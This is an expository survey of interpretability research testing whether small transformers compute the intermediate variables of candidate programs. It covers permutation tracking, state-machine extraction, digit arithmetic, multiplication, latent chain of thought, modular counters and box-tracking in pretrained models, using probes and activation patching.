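At the remaining positions, the state probe can't reliably recover the current state. If all permutations are equally likely, the product of the latest few gives no information about it, because the earlier ones could have produced any arrangement. For three objects, the probe is right one time in six. A parity-associative network already has the parity at these positions, so the probe should be right one time in three.

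The parity probe should reach 100% accuracy after a fixed number of layers under the parallel and parity-associative algorithms. Under the sequential and associative algorithms, it can improve only as fast as the state probe. It might not improve at all, since a network can encode a state so that no linear probe can read its parity.

### Predictions for prefix patching

The patching experiments use pairs of series that differ only in the first permutation. Suppose the clean series is the one above, which ends in 42135. The corrupted series begins with 12345 (no change) instead of 42315, so it ends in 32145. In prefix patching, the researchers run the network on the corrupted series but, at one layer, replace the residual stream at every position up to $t$ with its values from the clean run. They repeat this for every $t$ and every layer.

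After layer 1, patching in clean values at positions 0 and 1 restores the answer 42135 under both the sequential algorithm and the scan, because both use $a_0a_1$ from position 1. After layer 2, clean values at positions 0 to 2 are enough under the sequential algorithm, because position 3 still holds only $a_3$ and has not yet read the state from position 2. Under the scan, position 3 has already computed 32145, so patching the earlier positions does not restore the answer.

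The table below gives the predictions for eight permutations, assuming the parallel algorithm gathers all its information in layer 2. Each number is the length of the shortest prefix whose replacement restores the clean answer. It is also the number of states a probe can read at that layer, so probing and patching should agree under these three algorithms.

| After layer | Sequential | Associative scan | Parallel |
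|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The parity-associative algorithm's prediction depends on whether the final states of the two series in a pair have the same parity. If they do, only the complement differs between the two runs, and the shortest prefix grows as in the scan. If the parities differ, as with 42135 (even) and 32145 (odd), the last position acquires the wrong parity in an early layer. Patching the other positions in a later layer can restore the complement but not the parity, so the network outputs an odd arrangement. Averaged over both kinds of pair, patches in this middle region should restore the correct answer about half the time.

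The normalised logit difference measures how much of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs a patch closes. It compares only the clean and corrupted answers, so an intermediate value can occur when the network gives a third answer the highest probability. If both unpatched runs were equally confident and the patched network gives the two answers equal probability, the value is 1/2, however small that probability is. Separating the pairs by parity, as Li and colleagues also did, shows whether an intermediate value reflects a partly restored state.

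### Two kinds of network

For permutations of both three and five objects, the trained networks fell into two clusters, one matching the predictions of the associative algorithm and the other matching those of the parity-associative algorithm. Networks could fall into different clusters even when they differed only in the order of their training data. The same networks matched the associative algorithm in both the probing and the patching results.

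Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm. A 12-layer network can't use it and be correct on all 100 positions, because 12 layers reach only 13 states. They didn't find the fully parallel algorithm either, which is more surprising, because it is possible with three objects and its two counters should take fewer layers than a seven-layer scan.

Separating the patching pairs by parity supported the division into two clusters. In associative networks, the prefix grew the same way for same-parity and opposite-parity pairs, so these networks seem to compute parity along with the rest of the state. In parity-associative networks, same-parity pairs produced the scan's pattern, but opposite-parity pairs produced a pattern close to the parallel one. The change came at around layers 3 to 5. Separate probes for three objects assigned probability 1/3 to the correct state from about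 the second layer, as expected if the network encodes only the parity.

Prefix patching shows how much of the series matters at a given layer, but not which positions within the prefix carry the information, so Li and colleagues also zeroed the residual stream at one position at a time. Every position mattered in early layers, but the important positions were increasingly far apart in later ones, as they should be in a scan. With eight permutations, for example, the last answer draws on positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 after the first layer, and on positions 3 and 7 after the second. In later layers, Li and colleagues could also delete longer stretches just before the last position without affecting the answer, because the last position already held the information from them.

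The attention patterns differed too. In the early layers of parity-associative networks, Li and colleagues found "parity heads", attention heads that attend mostly to odd permutations. A network needs something like these heads to count odd permutations. They scored each head by the share of series lengths at which it paid significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The table gives the three highest scores in each kind of network.

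| Network | Three objects | Five objects |
|---|---|---|
| Parity-associative | 90%, 86%, 67% | 84%, 81%, 50% |
| Associative | 3%, 3%, 2% | 6%, 4%, 3% |

The strongest connections in associative networks formed a tree in which each layer reached further back. The tree contained redundant and crossing links, and Li and colleagues suspect that it is several overlapping trees, some of which are used for the answers at earlier positions. The patching results are stronger evidence than the tree, because Wen and colleagues showed that attention patterns can be a poor guide to what a network computes.

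For three objects, the parity complement is visible in the geometry of parity-associative networks. Near the last layer, the vectors for the six states form a triangular prism. One direction separates odd states from even ones, and each of the three edges along it joins an odd state to an even state. One possible arrangement pairs 123 with 213, 312 with 132, and 231 with 321, but the pairs varied between training runs, so a probe designed to read the complement in one network might fail in another that runs the same algorithm. In a network for five objects, the vectors formed four clusters according to where the first object ended up, with fourth and fifth place sharing a cluster.

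In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) extended the account to other groupings of states and found that parity is only one of the coarse summaries such networks can use.

### Accuracy on longer series

The two kinds of network also failed differently on series longer than those in training. Li and colleagues recorded the lengths at which accuracy on the whole state and on its parity fell below 98%. These lengths were the same in associative networks, but in parity-associative networks the parity stayed accurate on much longer series than the whole state did. Parity-associative networks can therefore get the complement wrong while getting the parity right, as expected if they compute the two separately. The associative networks generally handled longer series better, and Li and colleagues suspect that parity-associative networks compute the complement by a brittle method,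 perhaps relying on memorised cases.

Neither kind of network ran its algorithm in full generality. A 12-layer scan can cover $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ permutations, but accuracy dropped steeply soon after the training length of 100. At best, the networks had learned to combine stretches over the distances that occurred in training.

Other experiments suggest similar limits. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports results on permutations of five objects which suggest that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each series length, whereas a scan would reuse the same compositions. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained small transformers on similar problems and found that, without written intermediate steps, accuracy collapsed beyond a length that grew with the number of layers, even when training gave the correct state at every step. Beyond that length, the transformers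 still got right only the part of the answer that counting can compute.

### What decides which algorithm a network learns

Li and colleagues could tell early in training which kind of network they would get. The associative networks improved on parity and on the full state together, while the others first learned the parity over all 100 positions and then the state. For the comparisons below, they therefore classified networks by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full probing and patching results.

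They compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, with and without previous training on text, using up to 12 different orders of the training data. Size made little difference. The type of model and its starting weights mattered much more:

| Training before the permutation task | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| None | Split about evenly | Mostly parity-associative |
| Ordinary text | Split about evenly | Mostly associative |
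| Artificial documents with topics | Associative | Associative |
| Predicting parity | Parity-associative | Parity-associative |

A statistical model with four topics generates the artificial documents, which consist only of permutations of three objects. Each topic favours some permutations over others. Training on next-permutation prediction in these documents always led to an associative network, and a second set of topics had the same effect. Documents of random permutations did not change the proportions, so the structure of the documents seems to matter, not just extra training on the symbols.

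First training a network to predict parity had the opposite effect. Pretrained Pythia models usually learn the associative algorithm, but after this training they consistently learned the parity-associative one. Adding a reward for making parity linearly readable at an early layer also produced parity-associative networks. Starting with short series and gradually lengthening them had no clear effect. Of five GPT-2 models that Li and colleagues trained this way, two became associative and three parity-associative.

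An explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to another with the same design and task. For GPT-2, even the order of the training examples can determine whether parity is an intermediate variable.

### A state without a readable parity

An arrangement determines its parity, so a network that encodes the arrangement also encodes its parity. However, in some associative networks, linear probes recovered the arrangement but failed to recover its parity at any layer. In others, they recovered parity only at the last layer, as in a GPT-2 model that Li and colleagues trained from scratch on three objects.

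These results are compatible because a linear probe may be able to pick out each state even when no single plane divides the odd states from the even ones. In this reference's terms, the network has recoded the parity. The failed probe shows that parity isn't available in a simple linear form, which is some evidence against an early parity count like the one in the other cluster, but it doesn't show that the network lacks the information. Patching gives stronger evidence that these networks don't compute parity first, because the parity of the pair made no difference to how quickly the prefix grew.

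### Necessary but not sufficient

Li and colleagues describe the predicted results as "necessary, but not sufficient" conditions for each algorithm. A mismatch is evidence against an algorithm, but a different method could also produce matching results. The researchers expect the actual mechanism to be more complex and to depend on features of the input that none of their four algorithms includes.

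The scan's intermediate variables are products of consecutive permutations, such as $a_2a_3$, but the two probes read only the complete state and its parity. The patches show how far information has travelled by each layer, and any method whose reach doubles with every layer would give a similar curve. The evidence against a chain of single updates is therefore stronger than the evidence that the network computes the scan's exact values.

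The published version of the paper adds preliminary evidence from a natural-language version of the task, with instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3".

It remains an open question whether language models use the same mechanisms for other tasks that require tracking a state.

### State machines extracted from one-layer transformers

Earlier work appears to favour the step-by-step program. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers to output the state of a small machine after each symbol of a binary string, then tried to recover the machine from the trained network. The result is a Moore machine, a semiautomaton with a starting state and an output for each state.

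Adriaensen and Maene adapt L\*, an algorithm that learns a state machine through two kinds of query. The first is for the output on a particular string, which they get by running the transformer. The second is whether a proposed machine is correct. To check this, they divide the network's final-layer activations into regions, treat each region as a state, and compare the resulting machine with the proposed one. A disagreement leads either to a counterexample for L\* or to a finer division of the activations.

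The extraction recovered the exact target machine in almost every case and timed out on only three networks. Adriaensen and Maene then looked for the states in the final layer, where normalisation gives every vector the same length, so only its direction matters. For several tasks on which a network had generalised well, all the strings that ended in a given state produced vectors in nearly the same direction. On a gridworld with two places, the average cosine similarity between these vectors and their mean was above 0.999 for both states (1 means an identical direction). In networks that tracked string length modulo 2 or 3, the vectors for each state shared a direction only for lengths within the training range, and in networks trained on parity they never did.

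The successful networks cannot be running the machine, computing each state from the previous one, because they have only one layer. The states appear in that layer's output, and position $t+1$ would need a later layer to read the state at position $t$. Attention in the single layer has access only to the input symbols and their positions. The training task also requires the output layer to distinguish the states, so finding them there is little evidence of how the network computed them.

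The attention patterns suggest that the networks use a more direct method. The network trained to report whether a string contains any zeros attends strongly to zeros. On a task that depends only on the first symbol, the network attends to the first position. On the gridworld with two places, the latest move determines the place, and the network attends mainly to the current symbol. Adriaensen and Maene propose that one-layer transformers generalise well when a limited number of symbols determines the state. Some of these cases involve reset sequences, which are strings that lead to the same state from every starting state, such as two moves in the same direction on a gridworld with three places.

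The networks' errors fit this explanation. A machine that checks for zeros would enter a "zero seen" state after the first zero and stay there. But when the transformer was given a zero followed by a long run of ones, it switched to the wrong answer at position 54. The network for the first-symbol task failed in the same way at position 132. As the string grows, the decisive symbol receives a smaller share of the attention until it can no longer determine the output, a problem that a program copying its previous state forward would not have.

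Even when extraction succeeds, the machine may not describe the network's behaviour on long strings. For string length modulo 2, the method extracted the exact two-state machine from all three networks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the machine's agreement with the networks was 1 on strings of about 10 symbols but 0.64 at length 100.

Extraction can still correct a mistaken idea of what a network has learned. When Adriaensen and Maene trained networks only on valid strings of unnested brackets, the extracted machine lacked the intended machine's state for invalid strings. On random strings of about 100 symbols, the extracted machine agreed perfectly with the networks, whose score against the intended machine was 0.045. It accurately described the networks' outputs but did not show how the networks compute them. Adriaensen and Maene leave causal interventions to future work, and testing whether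 a network computes each state from the previous one would require a network with at least two layers.

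## Arithmetic networks whose variables are present but unused, or absent

In arithmetic, the candidate program is often just a formula, and a researcher can calculate the exact value of each part of it for any input. Darade and Thorat chose a task with this property. Their transformers receive a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and return the digit at that position in the base-$B$ form of $N$. Positions count from the right, starting at 0, so the correct digit is

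$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The formula has four steps when read as a program. For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, it raises 16 to the power 1, divides 255 by the result to get 15.9375, rounds down to 15, and takes the remainder after division by 16, which is again 15. For $D = 2$, the power is 256, the quotient is slightly below 1, and the answer is 0.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from scratch on numbers $N$ below 1,000 and bases $B$ from 2 to 30. On combinations of $N$ and $B$ absent from training, the networks averaged 99.83% accuracy, and two of the three made no mistakes.

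### Quotients that a probe can read

In the tests, each input gives $N$, $B$ and $D$ in that order, then a marker, and the network then writes the answer as two decimal digits. The position holding $D$ is the first that can draw on all three numbers, so it is a natural place for the formula's early steps. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes for each quantity at every position and layer, numbering layers from 0. They scored the probes by $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

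| Quantity | Where the probe does best | $R^2$ from activations | $R^2$ from $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | Position of $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | Position of $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor$ | Position of $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | First answer digit, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities become most readable in the order the formula needs them. A linear regression on the three raw numbers scores much lower (last column), so simple correlations with the input don't explain the result.

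However, much of this information was readable before training. Darade and Thorat repeated the probes on the same networks with their random starting weights, and measured how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score was closed by training. For $B^D$ at layer 0, training closed 98% of the gap. For the quotients at the position of $D$, it closed at most about a third on average at any layer. Since the score at layer 2 ended at 0.96, the untrained networks must already have scored about 0.94. Kutluozen and colleagues had also found that a linear probe can succeed on an untrained network. The score for the quotient is therefore weak evidence that the networks learned to compute it. The score for the answer is more informative, because it started at roughly 0.45 and training closed 89% of the gap.

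### What the answer positions take from the position of D

To test whether the networks use these quantities, Darade and Thorat first stopped the two positions that produce the answer from attending to the position of $D$ in selected layers, leaving all other attention unchanged.

| Layers in which attention to $D$ was blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
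| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

Layer 1 matters most, and its attention reads what layer 0 wrote. The quotient is most readable after layer 2, yet blocking every layer that could read it from there lowers performance by at most nine percentage points. This result is inconclusive because a probe can already read the quotient fairly well in earlier layers, and because removing a route can push a network into an unnatural state.

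Patching gives a cleaner test. In attention, each position supplies a key, which affects how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Darade and Thorat ran the network on one input, the source, but replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from the position of $D$ with those the same position had produced for a different input, the donor. They left the residual stream at the position of $D$ unchanged, so the patch altered only what the answer positions received from it through attention.

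Suppose the source is $N = 255$, $B = 16$, $D = 1$, with the answer 15. If the route carries the quotient, a donor with a different $N$, $B$ or $D$ should change the answer, but if it carries only $D$, only a donor with a different $D$ should. The table shows both predictions for three possible donors alongside the results over all the test inputs.

| Donor differs in | Quotient for the donor | Answer if the route carries the quotient | Answer if it carries only $D$ | Observed result |
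|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ (100) | 6.25 | 6 | 15 | Source answer in 100% of cases |
| $B$ (10) | 25.5 | 9 | 15 | Source answer in 100% of cases |
| $D$ (2) | 0.996 | 0 | 0 | Donor answer in 99.84% of cases |

The 9 in the second row rests on the assumption that the answer positions get the base, still 16, from somewhere else and use it to reduce 25. That row also rules out a route that carries $B^D$, because the donor's power would be 10, not 16. The first two rows therefore show that the answer positions don't take any of the formula's intermediate values from the position of $D$.

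These figures come from patching the route in all ten layers. Patching only layer 1 with donors that differed in $D$ produced the donor's answer in 68% of cases and the source's in 25%, though the rates differed greatly between the three networks. Information about $D$ evidently arrives through several layers.

### Where the three numbers meet

The formula's quantities could still have reached the answer from another position. Darade and Thorat searched for such a route backwards from the answer positions, keeping only the attention links whose removal clearly lowered accuracy. These circuits contained about 28% of the possible links between positions and still answered 93.40% of the test questions correctly. Of the 18 links that appeared in any of the three networks' circuits, 17 appeared in all three.

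In these circuits, $N$, $B$ and $D$ travel to the answer positions along mostly separate routes and meet only there. Darade and Thorat repeated the search with nine combinations of thresholds on each network. Only one link between the routes ever appeared, in three of the 27 searches, all on the same network. The search finds a nearly sufficient set of links, which need not be the smallest or the only one. The discarded links did contribute something, since six percentage points were lost without them.

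The formula may still describe the networks. Once the answer positions have received all three numbers, they could compute the power, the quotient and the remainder themselves. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there, and they limit their conclusion to the route they tested. They refuted one layout of the program, in which the position of $D$ computes the quotient and passes it on. In this reference's terms, the networks skip the quotient at that position, but they may compute another copy later. Darade and Thorat suggest that the unused copy exists because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations that are useful at the answer positions may produce similar quantities elsewhere as a by-product.

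### The running sum in multiplication

In the base-digit networks, the probe could read the variable, but the route did not use it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a variable that probes read much better in one of two networks with the same design. Both have two layers with four attention heads each. One learned to multiply four-digit numbers and the other did not.

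The usual written method multiplies pairs of digits, adds the products that belong to the same decimal place, and carries what is left over. With the digits numbered from the right, starting at 0, let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers and $r_{k-1}$ the carry from the previous place. The running sum for place $k$ combines the products and the carry:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

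The digit of the answer, $c_k$, and the next carry, $r_k$, both follow from the running sum. For $47 \times 86$ the calculation is:

| Place | Sum of products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7×8 + 4×6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4×8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 4042. The middle digits of a long product are the hardest, because they depend on many digit products and on carries from all earlier places.

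Bai and colleagues trained the successful network on examples that at first included the written calculation. With each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the calculation, until only the question and the answer remained. The network then solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps. They trained the other network only on questions and answers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and a larger 12-layer network did no better.

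At each answer digit, Bai and colleagues trained a linear probe for the running sum on the activations between the attention and the MLP of the second layer. For the digits from $c_2$ to $c_6$, the probe's average error was much lower in the successful network than in the failing one. They also ran a test without a probe, changing one digit of the question at a time and measuring how the network's scores for each answer digit changed. In the failing network, the scores for the middle digits didn't respond properly to some of the earlier digits on which they depend. A network that doesn't use the necessary inputs cannot have the correct running sum in any form, so the probe's high error is unlikely to mean only that the sum was stored in a form the probe couldn't read.

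The failing network's progress during training fits this account. It learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ quickly and $c_2$ later, but never learned the four digits from $c_3$ to $c_6$.

The attention patterns in the successful network suggest how it gathers the products. To produce $c_2$, the network needs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$. First-layer heads attend to $a_2$ and $b_0$ at the position of $b_0$, and to the other two pairs at the position of $b_2$. Second-layer heads then collect the results from those positions. The product $a_1b_1$ would therefore be available at the position of $b_2$, where a researcher following the written method would have no reason to look for it.

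Even there, a linear probe could miss the product. When a head divides its attention between two digits, its output is approximately a weighted average of two vectors, one for each digit. Any linear probe on that output gives a number that depends on $a_1$ plus a number that depends on $b_1$, and no such sum equals $a_1 b_1$ for all digits. The output still identifies the pair of digits, so a later MLP could compute the product or fuse the multiplication with the addition that follows.

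### Adding the missing variable to a failing network

Bai and colleagues used their diagnosis to propose a remedy. They trained a network on questions and answers only, but attached small linear predictors to two attention heads in the second layer and added a penalty for errors in predicting the running sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} \left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

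Here $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$ at digit $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on any written calculations.

Training the network to represent the running sum was enough for it to learn the task, which makes it more plausible that the missing variable explains the failure. The remedy is weaker evidence that the finished network computes each digit from the running sum. Bai and colleagues did not patch that variable, and the network also developed a head that attends at once to all the digits needed for an answer. The penalty may have helped mainly by training the network which digits to attend to.

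A missing variable has different implications in a failing network and a successful one. The failing multiplication network gets the middle digits wrong, and the absence of the running sum may be the reason, but that absence isn't evidence about whether another method could work. A network that always gave the right answer but had no running sum would have to be using another method or another form of the variable. The candidate program would then be at least partly wrong as an account of that network, though it could still be the best description of what the failing network would need to learn.

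In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) disputes the broader explanation that multiplication is hard because each digit depends on distant ones. Wei arranged the products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network multiplied all the sampled numbers correctly, up to 4,096 bits, by repeating the update. Transformers using the same grid layout learned the single update but failed when repeating it on larger grids.

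The variables a network needs therefore depend on the layout of the problem and the number of steps available. But Wei's network learned from the correct next state of the grid at every step, far more guidance than Bai and colleagues' failing network received. Both successes relied on intermediate values during training, so Wei's result doesn't undermine the explanation for that failure.

### Which states survive in a latent chain of thought

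Once the written steps are deleted, a network can calculate only in its ordinary layers. Latent chain of thought gives it extra steps made of vectors instead of words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examines one version, CODI, which trains the same network in two modes. The network writes out every state of a calculation in one mode, and in the other it goes through six latent steps and gives only the answer. Training also rewards similar activations in the two modes just before the answer.

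The task is a chain of multiplications and additions, modulo 50 in the main experiments:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first update gives $6 \times 9 + 1 = 55$, which reduces to an intermediate state of 5, and the second gives the answer, $5 \times 4 + 1 = 21$. Liang and Pan looked for the intermediate states with linear probes and with the logit lens, which applies the network's output layer to activations from earlier layers. They used a three-layer transformer and varied the number of updates.

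| Updates | Intermediate states readable during the latent steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | The only one, $s_2$ |
| 3 | Both in most training runs: $s_2$ early, $s_3$ near the end |
| 4 to 31 | Usually only the last, sometimes the last two |

With two updates, the intermediate state clearly affects the answer. Liang and Pan took pairs of inputs with the same last number but different values of $s_2$, and replaced the first input's activations at one step with the second's. The network then gave the second input's answer in 90% of cases when the replacement was made at the marker just before the latent steps, 80% at the first latent step, 72% at the second and only 0.5% at the fifth, although a probe could read $s_2$ at all six steps.

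The later copies of $s_2$ can still be useful. When Liang and Pan prevented the answer position from attending to any of the latent steps or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. It recovered to 94% when the answer position could read only the third latent step, and to 28% when it could read only the sixth. A copy can therefore be enough to produce the right answer even if changing it has a limited effect, probably because the answer position normally has other copies to read. So when a single patch has no effect, the network may still be able to use the variable at that place.

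When Liang and Pan corrupted the last input, $x_3$, and then restored the clean activations at the latent steps, accuracy didn't recover at all. Restoring those activations at the answer position after the second layer recovered accuracy completely. The network seems to compute $s_2$ in the latent steps and combine it with $x_3$ only at the end.

With four or more updates, patching again revealed a direct route for the last input. When an earlier input was corrupted, restoring activations at certain latent steps recovered some accuracy, generally more for inputs nearer the end. These patches trace the influence of the inputs but don't test the early states separately, so the network may skip those states or hold them in a form that the probes miss.

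### Updates that erase information

Liang and Pan explain the loss of early states by how much of each state still affects the answer. For example, if $x_t$ is 10, then $10s_{t-1} + 1$ modulo 50 depends only on the remainder of $s_{t-1}$ after division by 5. The update reduces 50 possible states to five, and no later update can restore the lost distinctions. An update merges states in groups of $d$, where $d$ is the largest number that divides both $x_t$ and the modulus. With a modulus of 50 and inputs drawn evenly from 1 to 49, 29 of the 49 inputs merge states. A network could therefore track the early part of the calculation coarsely and follow only the last few updates closely.

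With a prime modulus such as 41, no input merges states, so the answer still depends on the whole history. Even the last intermediate state was no longer readable there, but the network also mostly failed. The table gives its accuracy for some of the moduli that Liang and Pan tested, averaged over inputs of up to 32 numbers.

| Modulus | States written out | Latent steps | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
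| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.67% | 5.44% |
| 47 (prime) | 90.85% | 8.31% | 2.08% |
| 48 | 100% | 91.07% | 45.62% |
| 49 | 100% | 19.97% | 8.50% |
| 50 | 100% | 43.95% | 25.81% |

At modulus 50, the network with latent steps gets more than half of the answers wrong, so the absence of early states may partly reflect failure rather than a successful shortcut. Liang and Pan trained their linear probes only on inputs that the network answered correctly, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Modulus 48 is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the network is right 91% of the time and Liang and Pan report that the pattern of readable states was largely the same for composite moduli. The prime cases resemble the failing multiplication network, where a missing state could be part of the reason for the errors.

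A second task supports the explanation without relying on modular arithmetic. Liang and Pan replaced the formula with a fixed set of eight functions on 50 states and varied how many of the functions merged states. On long chains, the last intermediate state remained readable when some functions merged states but disappeared when none did.

The network did not follow a longer chain when given more latent steps, up to 20. Removing the training mode that writes out the states eliminated even the late states. By contrast, an ordinary three-layer transformer trained only on answers sometimes had every intermediate state readable at the next input, at least on chains of five updates. A five-layer version had almost no readable states, so their presence can depend on design details that aren't part of the candidate program.

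### Counters after the written steps are gone

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on semiautomata, mostly modular counters, while gradually removing the written steps. The network first learns to write every state. The training data then omit more and more states until the network must give the final one immediately.

Trained this way, four-layer transformers often learned to answer correctly after 15 to 25 updates, while training on final answers alone failed. Some single-layer networks also succeeded. A single layer cannot compute 25 states one after another, as the argument about layers showed, so the method these networks learned does not follow the step-by-step program they were trained on.

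Tsilivis and colleagues compared transformers with 4, 10 and 25 layers and about the same number of parameters. The wide, shallow networks were more likely to succeed, even though a 25-layer network could in principle use one layer for each of 25 updates. This suggests that training doesn't usually move the program's written states into successive layers. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing accuracy across designs rather than from probing or patching the states.

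Counters modulo a prime were also harder to learn by this method than counters whose modulus was of similar size but had several small factors. Tsilivis and colleagues offer a possible reason. A counter modulo 12 can be split into one modulo 3 and one modulo 4, because the two remainders together determine the remainder modulo 12. They prove that a transformer can use this split to simulate the counter with a narrower MLP, in a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Counters modulo 11 or 13 have no such split. The trained networks may use the split, but this is a conjecture. Probing them for the smaller remainders could help test it.

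The shortened networks were often less accurate on inputs with a different mix of symbols, even when they were almost perfect on familiar ones. Networks that still wrote out their states lost much less accuracy.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove what happens to the intermediate variables in one simplified network that learns to find the parity of a hidden selection of the input bits. The network has one layer, with attention that only adds weighted inputs and a fixed MLP that returns the parity of a whole number. At first, it learns to write the running parity after each selected bit. If those bits are 1, 1, 0, 1, it writes the states 1, 0, 0, 1, as in the state-bit program.

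The training then removes the written states one at a time, starting with the first. Each removal forces the network to include one more selected bit in its first answer. At the end, attention gives every selected bit a weight of −1 and every other bit a weight of 0, so the MLP receives −3 in this example and returns 1. With high probability, the final network is correct on every possible input. The proved training method needs the written states, but the finished network computes only their last value, directly from the sum of the selected bits.

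## Pretrained language models that answer without the expected intermediate step

The networks trained on permutations, counters and multiplication each learned a single task, and in many cases training rewarded correct intermediate states. A pretrained language model learns only to predict the next token of ordinary text, which doesn't require it to hold the values that a particular program would compute. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three such models in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using a task that seems to require a running record.

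### Objects moved between boxes

Each problem starts with the contents of seven boxes. Up to twelve operations follow, each of which puts a new object in a box, removes an object, or moves one between boxes. The text then stops partway through a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue it. A smaller example with three boxes is:

> The coin is in Box 0, the rope is in Box 1, the lamp is in Box 2. Put the comb into Box 1. Remove the lamp from Box 2. Move the coin in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

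The obvious candidate program keeps a table of the boxes and updates it after every operation:

| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | coin | rope | lamp |
| Put | coin | rope, comb | lamp |
| Remove | coin | rope, comb | empty |
| Move | empty | rope, comb, coin | empty |

Tang and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B without training them on the task. Most of the results come from CodeLlama-13B. They compared two pairs of hypotheses. H1 and H2 are about when the model works out the states as it reads the text, and H3 and H4 are about how it does so across layers.

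| Hypothesis | Expected probe result |
|---|---|
| H1: the model updates all the boxes as it reads | The last position holds the location of every object, whichever box the query names |
| H2: the model gathers information about one box once the query names it | The last position holds the contents of that box but not of the others |
| H3: the model applies the relevant operations one after another in successive layers | Earlier states of the queried box are most readable in earlier layers |
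| H4: the model combines the relevant operations in parallel | Earlier states are most readable in the same layers as the final state, but less accurately |

Under H4, a probe can partly succeed on an earlier state because that state shares most of its objects with the final one.

To test H1, Tang and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the 100 objects in their dataset to predict which box held it, if any. To test H2, they trained a probe for each object to predict whether it was in the queried box. They scored the probes only on objects mentioned in the text, because most of the 100 objects are missing from any given text.

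In CodeLlama-13B, probe accuracy on the whole world state stayed below 0.3 at every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Accuracy on the queried box reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Other probes could tell which objects the text had mentioned, so the last position holds information about the other objects, but not sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, which favours H2.

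The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the probes work, because most of the mentioned objects are not in the queried box and "absent" is often the right answer. The probes detected 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their positive answers were correct. Similar probes at the box numbers within the operations, used to read the contents of each box at that point in the text, did much worse. They detected 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their positive answers were correct. The model therefore seems to assemble the contents of a box mainly after the query.

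The results also favoured H4. The earlier states of the queried box did not become readable in earlier layers, however many operations had affected the box. CodeLlama-13B often fails at the task. When the queried box wasn't empty, it gave the exact contents in only 2% to 29% of cases, depending on the number of relevant operations. For this test, however, Tang and colleagues used only examples that the model answered correctly. Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, and its layers didn't show the states in sequence either. Wrong answers therefore probably don't explain the missing sequence, although a low score for the whole world state could partly reflect a model that tracks the boxes badly.

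### A tag for removed objects

Tang and colleagues used patching to trace how the model retrieves an object that the text has put in a box. Attention heads in early layers link the object to the box number beside it. When the query repeats that number, heads in the middle layers attend to the earlier mention and pass on the object's place in the order of the text. Heads in later layers use that place to find the object and copy its name. The model can look up several objects at once this way, without a table.

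Removals need a different mechanism, because the model has to leave out an object that the text mentions. Tang and colleagues compared an object's rank among the possible next tokens with and without a sentence that removed it. The removal lowered the object's rank relative to other objects, and it also did so, though by less, when the query was about a different box. The model seems to suppress a removed object whichever box the query is about. This causes no errors in the original dataset, because each object there is in only one box.

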